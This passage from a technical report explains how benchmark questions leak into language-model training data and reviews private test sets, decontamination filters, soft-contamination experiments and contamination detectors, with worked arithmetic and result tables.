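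Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the questions. Readers can find faults such as the unstated `edit_only` requirement in SWE-bench Verified only if they can see the task. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor inspect a random sample. If fewer than 95% of the questions were good, the chance that a random sample of 100 contained no bad ones would be at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Before the audit, the benchmark's creators can publish a cryptographic commitment, which keeps the questions hidden but prevents anyone from swapping them later. The audit works for faults that the auditor recognises, but it exposes 100 questions to another reader, and a small benchmark may not have that many to spare.

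### What private twins of public benchmarks revealed

A private set can also show how far contamination has inflated the public scores, if its questions are equally hard. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K, without help from language models. Annotators shown four GSM8K questions and one GSM1k question picked out the GSM1k question 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People solved slightly more GSM1k questions than GSM8K questions in 15 minutes, and GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are unlikely to have seen GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

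In an earlier version of the paper, with 1,250 questions, Zhang and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by up to 13 percentage points on the new questions. The later version has 1,205 questions and reports a largest drop of 8 points. For that version they also let models write up to 1,000 tokens instead of 256, because the old limit had cut off some answers. The longer limit may explain part of the change, and the lower figure is the better one to cite.

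Drops were common among the Phi and Mistral models, while the strongest models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to have larger drops, which is consistent with memorisation, but this relationship explained only about a third of the variation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Top models also scored above 95% on GSM8K, which left little room for a leak to raise their scores.

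In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote a second, more strictly matched set of questions for part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They call the new set a retro-holdout because they wrote it after the original was released. It had to pass four tests: both sets had to be equally hard for models that predate TruthfulQA, the questions had to be similar in meaning, people had to be unable to tell the sets apart, and so did a trained classifier.

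Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-4 lost 11 points and GPT-3.5 lost 13, so the leading companies' models were affected too. Questions about misconceptions are probably easier to answer from memory than by reasoning, which could explain why strong models showed a gap here but not in arithmetic.

Haimes and colleagues also applied their tests to GSM1k and found that it was distinguishable from GSM8K, so some of that gap may come from differences between the questions. The tests found no such difference for their own twin, but they could have missed one. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on difficulty was 7 to 8 points. Still, a difference in difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap.

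### Newer comparisons of public and private scores

The results from both twins are out of date, because they cover models from 2024 or earlier and GSM8K no longer separates the best models. Developers now often keep some of a new benchmark's questions private from the start, so that no one has to write imitations later. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), for example, has 731 public programming tasks, another 276 from startups' private code, and 858 held back for later checks.

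Most recent comparisons found little difference between public and private questions. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, ability estimates from the two sets correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations, and most differences were smaller than the margin of error. In *GreekMMLU* (2026), a general-knowledge test in Greek, the correlation was about 0.99. Correlation alone is weak evidence, because it would be just as high if a leak raised every model's public score by ten points. *GIM* avoids this problem by also comparing the scores themselves.

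These results come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so many of the models had presumably finished training before the public questions appeared and had no contamination to detect. The comparison still provides a baseline. If a gap appears in later models, a difference in difficulty can't easily explain it.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) randomly splits 1,000 tasks for tool-using agents into public and private halves. Across 20 frontier models, the gap between the halves ranged from -0.8 to 9.6 percentage points. With 500 tasks in each half, chance alone can produce a gap of 5 or 6 points for a single model. If one half happens to be easier, most models' gaps also shift in the same direction. A gap much larger than other models' is therefore more suspicious than one they all share. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps only as a signal for further checks.

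Scores on public and hidden questions can differ for reasons other than training on the public ones. In the competition described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), planning scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden questions. But the analysts ran only each team's best public submission on the hidden questions, and picking the highest of many scores favours lucky ones, so luck alone could produce a gap. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the full set of tasks than on the public part, because the private part contains more of the easier tasks.

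### Releasing a question without its text

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose a format that anyone could download and use for testing but not for training. Authors would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish only the numbers that the model computes from it. The format needs three properties:

- **Irreversibility:** recovering the question's text from the numbers must be too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile.
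- **Equivalence:** a model must give about the same output from the numbers as from the text.
- **Interoperability:** it must be possible to translate the numbers for use in other models.

The proposal relies on how Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, produce text. In every layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. Software normally stores these in a cache, so the model doesn't have to process the question again for every word of its answer. To begin answering, the model needs only this cache and the last token's internal state just before the final layer. It computes the first word of the answer from them, adds that word's keys and values to the cache, and continues with the next word.

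For a question of t tokens and a model with L layers, the authors would publish:

(keys and values of tokens 1 to t in layers 1 to L; state of token t after layer L-1; correct answer in plain text)

Ordinary training, by contrast, needs the words themselves, because the model learns to predict each token x_i from the ones before it by minimising the sum of -log P(x_i | x_1, ..., x_(i-1)). These files don't contain the words, so a crawler that collected them would add nothing useful to the training text.

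The paper has no experiments. Nobody has released a benchmark in this form, compared its scores with those from the plain text, or tried to train on it. For translation between models, Al-Lawati and colleagues rely on related work that joined parts of different networks or transferred small add-ons between models. That work suggests translation works better between similar architectures. This would be a serious problem for a benchmark, because models that resemble the anchor would have an advantage.

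Irreversibility is also doubtful. Al-Lawati and colleagues report that attackers have recovered text from such caches, though less easily with newer forms of attention, and suggest adding noise or keeping the anchor model's weights secret. But equivalence seems to allow a simpler attack, because if a model can use the cache as though it had read the question, someone can tell it to repeat the question. Even without the question's text, a developer could keep the cache fixed and train the model to produce the published answer from it. The format might therefore prevent accidental contamination, as encryption does, but not stop a determined developer.

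This approach would also require large files. The cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 gigabytes with Llama 2 7B, or about 350 megabytes after very strong compression. The approach also suits single questions better than agent tasks, where each step depends on what the agent did before.

### Access, effect, cost and evidence

The evidence levels in the table refer to effects on contaminated scores, except for watermarks, where they refer to detection. The green-list watermark reaches level 3 because Huang and colleagues tested it independently, although they were promoting a rival method. Private test sets reach level 3 because GSM1k and the TruthfulQA twin measured score gaps in models that nobody had deliberately contaminated.

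| Protection | Access needed | Measured effect | Main cost | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | None to add it; corpus access to filter | None on scores; several models recite the BIG-bench string | Almost none | 1 |
| Encryption with a published key | None | None measured | An extra step for users | 1 |
| Licence or gated download | None | None measured | Slower access for honest users | 1 |
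| Green-list watermark | Next-token predictions and tokenizer | Detected most leaks that raised scores by about 5 points | Rewording spoils some questions | 3 |
| Word-pair watermark | Black-box, with thousands of outputs | Detected 58 of 60 leaks in fine-tuning | Rewording spoils a few questions | 2 |
| Private test set | Black-box, or weights to run the model locally | Scores up to 8 points lower on GSM1k and 16 on the TruthfulQA twin | Outsiders can't check the questions; closed models expose them | 3 |
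| Third party, secure processor or joint encrypted computation | Cooperation of the model's owner | Only running time measured | From about 1% more time to about 230 times as much | 1 |
| Cached representations | Weights of the anchor and tested models | None measured | Large files, unreadable questions, possible bias between models | 1 |

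## Removing test questions from training data

Once a benchmark is public, its authors depend on model developers to keep the questions out of training. Developers who describe how they do this mostly search the training text for passages that overlap with test questions, then delete them. A typical filter works like this:

1. The developer normalises both texts, for example by converting them to lower case and dropping punctuation, so that a change in formatting doesn't hide a match.
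2. A program splits each test question into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A question of L words contains L - n + 1 of them.
3. The program stores these n-grams in an index that it can search very quickly.
4. It goes through the training text and looks up every run of n words in the index.
5. It applies a threshold, which can be a single match or a minimum share of matching n-grams.
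6. It deletes either the matching passage or the whole document.

Deleting only the matching passage preserves more useful text than deleting the whole document, but it can leave the solution further down the page. With a small n, the filter deletes harmless text because many programming problems share stock phrases, such as those about the number of test cases. Increasing n reduces these false matches but causes the filter to miss short questions and lightly edited ones.

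### A copy the filter catches and a paraphrase it misses

One task in MBPP, the set of short Python tasks, asks how far the 0s can outnumber the 1s in any part of a binary string. The original wording has 25 words, so it contains 25 - 13 + 1 = 13 different 13-grams. The first is "write a function to find the maximum difference between the number of 0s". Suppose a filter deletes any text that shares at least one 13-gram with the question:

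| Training text | Shared 13-grams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The question, word for word | 13 | Deleted |
| The question with "0s" changed to "zeros" | 0 | Kept |
| "By how much can the zeros exceed the ones in some stretch of a binary string?" | 0 | Kept |
| An exercise asking for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list | 0 | Kept |

Changing "0s" is enough to defeat the filter because it is the 13th of the 25 words and therefore appears in every 13-gram.

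Spiesberger and colleagues found the list exercise in the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3. It is the same problem as the test question if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as -1, although the two look unrelated. The string 100010 becomes -1, +1, +1, +1, -1, +1, and the largest sum of neighbouring numbers is 3, from the three 0s in a row. A model that can solve the list exercise needs only this conversion to solve the test question.

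Translation also removes the overlap, so an English n-gram filter would find nothing to match in an Arabic copy of a test question. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small models on Arabic translations of questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. Accuracy on the English originals rose in all four, from 57.7% to 69.0% for a Mistral model but only from 55.3% to 58.1% for a Qwen model. The comparison models trained on English practice questions but no extra Arabic ones, so part of the gain may come from additional practice. The paper tested methods that detect contamination from a model's output, not corpus filters.

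### What developers say they do

Developers have published quite different rules for recognising test questions in training text:

| Model | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | A shared 13-gram |
| GPT-4 | A shared string of 50 characters |
| Olmo 3 | A shared 13-gram, followed by further checks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Five or more exact question-answer pairs in a document, or more than 40% overlap in 20-grams |

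Spiesberger and colleagues compared developers' descriptions of how they removed test questions from the training data for nine model releases. The n-grams they used to find matches ranged from 10 to 20 words or tokens, and every method described in any detail compared wording. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check for similar meaning, and it didn't explain how the check worked.

A published filtering rule doesn't guarantee that the data are clean. Qwen2.5-Math's developers report using a 13-gram filter, but the model still completed more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word in Wu and colleagues' test.

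Anthropic describes its filtering in unusual detail in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it published with the model in November 2025. It applied the two rules in the table and also dropped documents with canary strings. But a web page that discusses a single test question could pass all three checks. It contains fewer than five question-answer pairs and may have no canary string. It could also stay under the 40% limit if that limit is a share of the document's 20-grams, though the card is unclear on this.

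Anthropic then searched the data by hand and found that some test material had survived, including rephrased questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with official solutions and model-written answers. The card gives an example of the effect on one question, which asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. If the probability in lowest terms is m/n, the answer is m + n. Claude excluded the empty set twice and got 27,903/32,768, which would make the answer 60,671. The true probability is 27,904/32,768 = 109/128, so the correct answer is 237, and Claude wrote 237 despite its error. Anthropic takes this mismatch between working and answer as a sign of memorisation.

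Later system cards are less consistent. Anthropic still included a section on decontamination in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. According to an online summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company also filtered images by comparing compact fingerprints, but some leakage was inevitable. *Section 6*, another page of the summary, reports that Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because it couldn't resolve concerns about contamination.

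Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has no section on decontamination. Its description of the training data names only "deduplication and classification" as examples of cleaning methods. Deduplication removes repeated training text, which is different from removing test questions. Anthropic may well filter out test questions as before, but the description doesn't give its settings.

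### Searching by meaning instead of wording

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed the LLM decontaminator, a two-step filter for finding reworded test questions, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. First, an embedding model converts each test question and each training text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program finds the k training texts whose vectors are most similar to each question's. Second, a strong language model, such as GPT-4 at the time, reads each pair and judges whether the training text might be a rephrased version of the question.

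Spiesberger and colleagues built their search of Olmo 3's data on the same idea. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two texts' vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. A similarity threshold would be a poor filter by itself, because only 60% to 85% of pairs scoring above 0.8 were semantic duplicates, and many other duplicates had lower scores.

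Using only a judge would be too expensive, because comparing each of MBPP's 257 test questions with all of the roughly 350 million pieces of text searched would take about 90 billion judgments. Judging only the 100 closest matches per question from each of five datasets reduces this to 128,500.

Embedding the text also takes a lot of computation. Embedding 260 gigabytes, nearly all of it a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pre-training data, took about two days on eight H100 graphics processors. At that speed, all of the pre-training data would take about 1,600 processor-days. A large developer could do that, but it is far more computation than matching n-grams requires.

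The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also made mistakes. On 190 human-labelled pairs, it identified at least 96% of those that were nearly identical or posed the same task in other words. It did worse when the training text posed a more general problem that included the test question, missing 16.5% of such pairs for MBPP and 30.4% for Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Even a low rate of such errors produces many false flags when most candidates are not duplicates, so a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the flagged pairs.

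Spiesberger and colleagues also trained two smaller open models to imitate these judgments, as a step towards a cheaper filter that anyone could use. In testing, 97% to 98% of the pairs the models flagged were duplicates according to the original labels, and they found 84% of the duplicates for Codeforces and 89% for MBPP. However, a quarter of the test pairs were duplicates. Duplicates are much rarer in a real corpus, so a larger share of the flagged texts would be false alarms.

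### What remained in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's open data, including a 1% sample of the pre-training text and all of the data used to train the base model to follow instructions. The Olmo team had already run its own filter on this data.

One search for semantic duplicates found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the 468 Codeforces problems. The Codeforces figure is probably too low, because the search covered only 1% of the pre-training data, checked only the closest matches and used a judge that missed some duplicates. Only 28.4% of Codeforces problems had a duplicate as their single closest match, so checking that match alone would have found far fewer. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. The search found none for MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries.

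They then applied the published rules to the confirmed duplicate pairs. GPT-4's 50-character rule did best, removing 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.27% of the MBPP pairs. GPT-3's 13-gram rule removed 6.1% and 0.10%, and the Olmo 3 pipeline did slightly worse. The Opus 4.5 pipeline removed only 0.78% and 0.04%, presumably because its thresholds are stricter. All the methods together, including three standard ones that aren't tied to a particular model, removed 10.9% and 0.57%.

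These results may make the filters look slightly weaker than they are, since the Olmo team's filter had presumably already removed some of the easiest cases. But a filter that compares wording could not have caught most of these pairs. In 63% of the Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts described different problems that the same algorithm solves. Another 15% of the Codeforces pairs were nearly word-for-word restatements, and the filters seem to have missed some of those too, since all the filters combined removed only 10.9% of the pairs.

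A semantic duplicate also doesn't necessarily give the model a usable answer, because both the definition and the judge's instructions focus on the problem rather than the accompanying solution. For example, the fine-tuning data contained a reworded contest problem about strings of up to 200,000 letters, but the solution beside it tries every possible substring, which is far too slow at that length. The judge's final check was also somewhat looser than the formal definition. The training text only had to give significant insight into a major part of the test problem, whereas under the definition, learning to solve the training problem had to be enough to solve the test problem. The 75.9% is therefore better read as the share of problems with closely related training material than as the share with leaked answers.

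The search also found exact duplicates. One of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning datasets contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, including about 70% of the puzzles with grids of four by four or larger. An ordinary 13-gram filter with ZebraLogic in its index should have caught these copies, so the problem was probably in how the filter was applied. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

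The team had reported that Olmo 3 scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before reinforcement learning and 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably explains the increase. The leak may not explain all of it, since reinforcement learning can also improve reasoning and they had no version trained without the puzzles to compare with.

### How much soft contamination raises scores

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues first fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half of a benchmark's questions, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves. If training only helped the model memorise particular questions, its score on the unseen half should not improve.

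On MuSR, accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, whether the model had trained on exact copies or on new stories built from the same underlying logic. Training on the non-duplicate texts in the corpus that most resembled the questions changed accuracy by less than three points. Some of the gain probably came from imitating a strong teacher, because accuracy reached only 81% to 83% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions.

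Results differed on the other two benchmarks. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the half the model had seen but only 2.4 on the unseen half, while reworded copies raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively. On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped on both halves, but reworded copies had little effect, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost nine points. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles, so this test did not isolate the effect of the added copies.

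These experiments used far more duplicates than a model would normally see, so a second set tried to match the natural rate. For an average MBPP question, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were semantic duplicates, which is about 4 in every 10,000 training texts. The second set applied this rate to MuSR because Olmo 3's data seemed to contain no duplicates of it that could interfere. In one run, four newly created semantic duplicates of each of 125 questions replaced 500 of the 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. A clean run used only ordinary examples, and a third run used exact copies of the questions in place of the semantic duplicates.

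The table shows accuracy on the 125 questions without duplicates after ten passes through the data:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points compared with clean fine-tuning. On the questions that had duplicates, the gains were 13 to 17 points. All these differences were statistically significant, but the tests account only for variation between questions, not between training runs.

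For Olmo 3, half or more of the gap between the contaminated and clean runs may come from a drop in the clean run's score. Halfway through training, after five passes, the clean run scored 57.4%, slightly above the contaminated run. It then fell to 51.0%, while the contaminated run rose to 62.4%, only five points above the clean run's earlier score. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, and the clean Olmo model ended up barely above that. The duplicates may have taught Olmo how to approach this type of puzzle at all, which a stronger model would already know. The Qwen results are more convincing because those models also improved with clean data, and the contaminated runs still did better.

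The "natural" rate is also debatable because it comes from MBPP, whose short exercises have many equivalents online. MuSR's own rate in the same data was apparently zero. All 125 questions had duplicates at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, and the model was trained on each of them ten times. The experiment shows that a few duplicates per question can matter in a short round of fine-tuning. Like other fine-tuning experiments, it doesn't show how much a typical score is inflated, and none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters. However, developers now often create rephrased training text on purpose, so closed models may have been trained on more duplicates than Olmo 3 was.

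### Is it contamination or ordinary learning?

The gains on unseen questions could mean that the models had learned something useful. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the learning is mostly shallow, meaning it carries over to other questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. For MuSR, the related benchmark was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, and Olmo 3's score on it stayed flat. But that score was only 28%, and guessing would get about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. For ZebraLogic, the related benchmark was a set of science questions, and results on those are weak evidence about logic puzzles.

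In the better comparisons, some of the learning carried over to other benchmarks. Training on reworded MBPP tasks raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on semantic duplicates of MuSR also modestly improved Qwen3-8B's score on TrueDetective. The evidence that the learning is shallow is therefore weaker than the evidence that scores rise.

This supports the main objection to treating soft contamination as a fault. A student who practises finding the largest sum in a list and then solves the question about 0s and 1s has learned an algorithm rather than cheated. Many developers want to train their models on every common type of task, and users may not care whether a model can handle unfamiliar ones.

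Some developers deliberately look for training text that resembles benchmark questions. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *FLUX* to select web pages for pre-training. They embedded the official practice questions of nine benchmarks and took the 10% of sampled documents closest to any of them as examples of good data. They then trained a fast classifier to recognise similar documents. Their pipeline keeps a document if either this classifier or an older, more general one accepts it. Adding this selection step raised a small model's average benchmark score from 45.5% to 48.2%.

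The documents were selected using practice questions, not test questions, but those closest to the practice questions are presumably also more likely than others to contain semantic duplicates of the test questions. The same nine benchmarks were used to guide the selection and to evaluate the model, so we can't tell from the higher score whether the model became better in general or only at these types of question.

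Spiesberger and colleagues accept the objection but give two replies. First, people normally take a benchmark score to measure performance on problems separate from the training data, so developers should say so when that isn't the case. Second, handling problems similar to known ones, even perfectly, may not be the same as handling new ones.

Which side is right depends on what the score is meant to measure. Practice on similar functions is fair preparation if MBPP is meant to measure whether a model can write short, ordinary Python functions, but it makes the score misleading if the aim is to measure whether the model can reason through unfamiliar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a related benchmark beside the main one, provided the model scores well above chance on it. If only the main score rises, the improvement is probably shallow.

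### Who can filter, and how well it works

All these filters need corpus access, which only the developer has for a closed model.

As with watermarks, the evidence levels below refer to finding duplicates. Both types of filter reach level 3 because Spiesberger and colleagues tested them on naturally occurring text. The evidence about benchmark scores is less direct because it comes from experiments such as those with the paired Hubble models, which compare training with and without test questions. These experiments show what a perfect filter could prevent, but they don't test real filters.

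| Filter | Effect on exact duplicates | Effect on semantic duplicates | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching n-grams or substrings | Catches long copies if the developer applies it to every dataset and benchmark; strict thresholds and changes in formatting let some through | The best rule removed 6.5% of Codeforces pairs and 0.27% of MBPP pairs | 3 |
| Embedding search with a judge | The judge recognised at least 96% of near-identical pairs | The judge recognised at least 96% of reworded pairs and 70% to 84% of those where the training problem was more general; it can't recognise pairs that the search misses | 3 |

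Developers who are thorough can therefore remove most exact copies with little computation. Finding semantic duplicates takes much more, and developers still have to decide which of them a model should be allowed to learn from. Benchmark authors can make each remaining duplicate less useful by renewing the questions or generating variants of them.

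## Detecting leaked questions and leaving them out of the score

Evaluators can't change what a trained model learned from, but they can choose which questions to count. In detect-then-filter scoring, they give each question a leak score, which estimates how likely the model is to have trained on it. They then drop the questions that score above a threshold and report accuracy on the rest.

An evaluator with access to the training corpus can base the leak score on overlap with the training text, as developers do when they filter their data, but evaluators rarely have that access. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) checked the top ten models on one leaderboard in October 2024 and found that developers had not disclosed the training data for any of them (*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*).

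If the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to each token, a likelihood score is an option. A common one, Min-K% Prob, uses only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If I is the set of those tokens, then:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|I|) × sum over i in I of log P(x_i | x_1, ..., x_(i-1))

Unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and training on the text raises those probabilities. With K = 20, the score for a 20-token question uses the four least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, the score is -3.5. If training has raised them to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the score is -1.1, which looks more like a leak.

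An evaluator with black-box access can hide part of a question, such as a wrong answer option, and ask the model to fill it in. Even a model good enough to work out the right answer is unlikely to guess which wrong answers the benchmark uses. Fu and colleagues consider the assumption behind such tests unverified.

### What an imperfect detector leaves behind

Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked. A detector catches 80% of the leaked questions and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. The evaluator drops 240 leaked and 70 clean questions, which leaves 60 leaked and 630 clean. Leaked questions now make up 60/690 = 8.7% of the scored set, down from 30%.

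Suppose also that the model would get 50% without the leak, but answers 90% of the leaked questions correctly. Its score is (350 + 270)/1,000 = 62% on the full benchmark and (315 + 54)/690 = 53.5% on the filtered set, so 3.5 of the 12 points of inflation remain. The same detector does much worse on a badly contaminated benchmark. If 700 questions had leaked, 140 of the 410 questions left after filtering would be leaked ones, or 34%.

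These scores are based on the assumption that the dropped questions are as hard as the rest, but the 70 clean ones may be easier, because models also assign high likelihood to simple, predictable text that wasn't in their training data. If the model answers all 70 correctly, the filtered score is (280 + 54)/690 = 48.4%, which is below the true 50% even though leaked questions remain. Even a perfect detector could bias the score, because questions don't leak at random. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates more often for easier Codeforces problems, so dropping every problem with a duplicate would leave a harder test.

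In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) object to detect-then-filter scoring partly because missed leaks keep inflating the score and filtering may introduce selection bias. They have an interest in the comparison because they propose a correction that keeps every question, but the arithmetic supports them.

### How well detectors find individual texts

Current detectors are unlikely to catch 80% of leaks while losing only 10% of clean questions. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and found eight assumptions behind the detectors, such as that a model assigns higher probability to text it has seen. They tested three on models with known training data, usually with 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts per dataset. They measured AUC, the chance that a seen text gets a more suspicious score than an unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

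The detectors performed close to chance on pre-training text. On fine-tuning data, their AUC ranged from no better than chance to 0.994 on one medical dataset. Combining their tests with earlier criticism, Fu and colleagues conclude that six of the eight assumptions can fail. When they took seen and unseen texts from different subject areas, the AUC depended mostly on which area was easier to predict. A detector that only distinguishes subjects can therefore look accurate in a badly designed test.

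The pre-training texts in these tests were ordinary documents that appeared about once or twice in the models' training data. A benchmark question copied to dozens of websites should be easier to detect, as repeated questions were in the Hubble models. But detectors could barely identify questions that appeared only once in those models' training data, and even a single copy can raise a score.

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that tested whether newer detectors do better. Teams had full access to a model's weights and tried to tell which code files it had trained on. To remove easy cases, the organisers trained a simple classifier on word counts and kept only the files it got wrong. They ran the final test on unseen files, using one model that the teams knew and one that they didn't.

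The winner, SERSEM, gives more weight to comments, long variable names and other signs of a human author than to standard code, and also uses the model's internal activations. It reached an AUC of 0.773 on the known model and 0.753 on the other. The four other methods, including Min-K% Prob, scored between 0.563 and 0.613. One of them had reached 0.66 in its developers' own test but 0.591 on the same model in the final. The results include only two teams' systems, so better methods may exist.

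These AUCs can be applied to the 1,000-question example by assuming that the leak scores of leaked and clean questions follow bell curves of equal width. In the table, the evaluator accepts the loss of 10% of the clean questions:

| AUC | Leaked questions caught, out of 300 | Leaked share of the questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 30 | 30% |
| 0.6 (typical likelihood score in the competition) | 53 | 28% |
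| 0.773 (SERSEM) | 124 | 22% |
| 0.93 | 240 | 8.7% |

The detector in the example therefore needs an AUC of about 0.93. With a detector that has SERSEM's AUC, an evaluator could still catch 80% of the leaks by lowering the threshold, but would then discard about 41% of the clean questions. Katzy and colleagues note the same trade-off and add that all the methods take a lot of computation.

### Testing a whole benchmark at once

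Other detectors pool weak evidence from many questions to judge a whole dataset. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir et al., 2026) presents one called CoDeC. It measures the average log-probability a model assigns to a question, first alone and then with another question from the same dataset placed before it. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra question usually raises this value by showing the format and vocabulary. If the model has trained on the dataset, the extra question adds little and can lower the value by disrupting recall. The contamination score is the share of questions whose log-probability falls.

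In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K% Prob. About 100 questions are enough for a stable CoDeC score. However, CoDeC doesn't identify which questions to drop, and related training data can also raise its score. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, CoDeC gave a high score to MMLU questions the model had not seen.

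An independent test was much less favourable. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) applied CoDeC and two other whole-dataset detectors to 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. CoDeC was right in 71 of 144 cases, counting unclear results as wrong. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 105 of 144, and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 25 of 47.

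CoDeC did badly because Zarzecki and colleagues gave it a harder test. Zawalski and colleagues had compared training datasets with quite different unseen ones, whereas Zarzecki and colleagues tested whether CoDeC could tell which part of a single dataset a model had trained on. On four parts of the Pile, an open collection of training text, CoDeC flagged both the training and the held-out texts every time. This partly reflects different definitions of contamination, since Zawalski and colleagues intend CoDeC to respond to closely related training data too. But developers may legitimately train on GSM8K's practice questions, and CoDeC can't distinguish that from a leak of the test questions.

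LLM Dataset Inference combines several likelihood scores to test whether a model was trained on a set of suspect questions, by comparing them with a reference set that the model was not trained on. The two sets must otherwise be alike, as they were on the Pile, where the method was right in 28 of 32 cases. On the open model OLMo 2, it was right in 12 of 18 cases, while always answering "not trained" would have been right in 15. It wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had been trained on the practice questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading-comprehension test, possibly because those questions differ in style or difficulty from the test questions used as the reference.

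Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model to write reference texts, so it doesn't need a natural reference set. With only 2,000 texts per dataset, the artificial texts were easy to tell from real ones, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases on the Pile. It was right in 23 when the generator was trained on nearly all of the data, but few benchmarks have enough text to train such a generator.

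*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes invalid tests from underpowered ones. A test is invalid if the reference set doesn't match the suspect questions, and underpowered if it is too small to detect the leak. Adding questions can fix an underpowered test, but it only makes an invalid test's wrong result look more certain. Evaluators shouldn't treat a benchmark as clean just because an underpowered test found no leak.

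### Limiting the share of leaked questions

Some methods limit how many of a weak detector's mistakes reach the final set. They do this by controlling the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of leaked questions among those kept as clean.

Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, do this for several models at once. If evaluators filtered separately for each model, each would end up with its own set of questions, and the scores would not be comparable. The basic procedure treats every question as leaked until there is evidence against it:

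1. The evaluator collects m calibration texts that every tested model has trained on.
2. For each model, the evaluator counts how many of these texts look at least as unfamiliar to the model as the question does. The p-value is (1 + count)/(m + 1). With 99 calibration texts, two of which look as unfamiliar, it is 0.03.
3. The evaluator takes the question's highest p-value across the models, because a leak to any one of them is enough to exclude it.
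4. The evaluator sorts the n questions by this value, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most αr/n, and keeps those r questions.

A leaked question has a p-value of t or less at most a fraction t of the time. With the cutoff at αr/n, we therefore expect at most about n × αr/n = αr leaked questions among the r kept, a share of α. This cutoff comes from the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way of limiting false discoveries.

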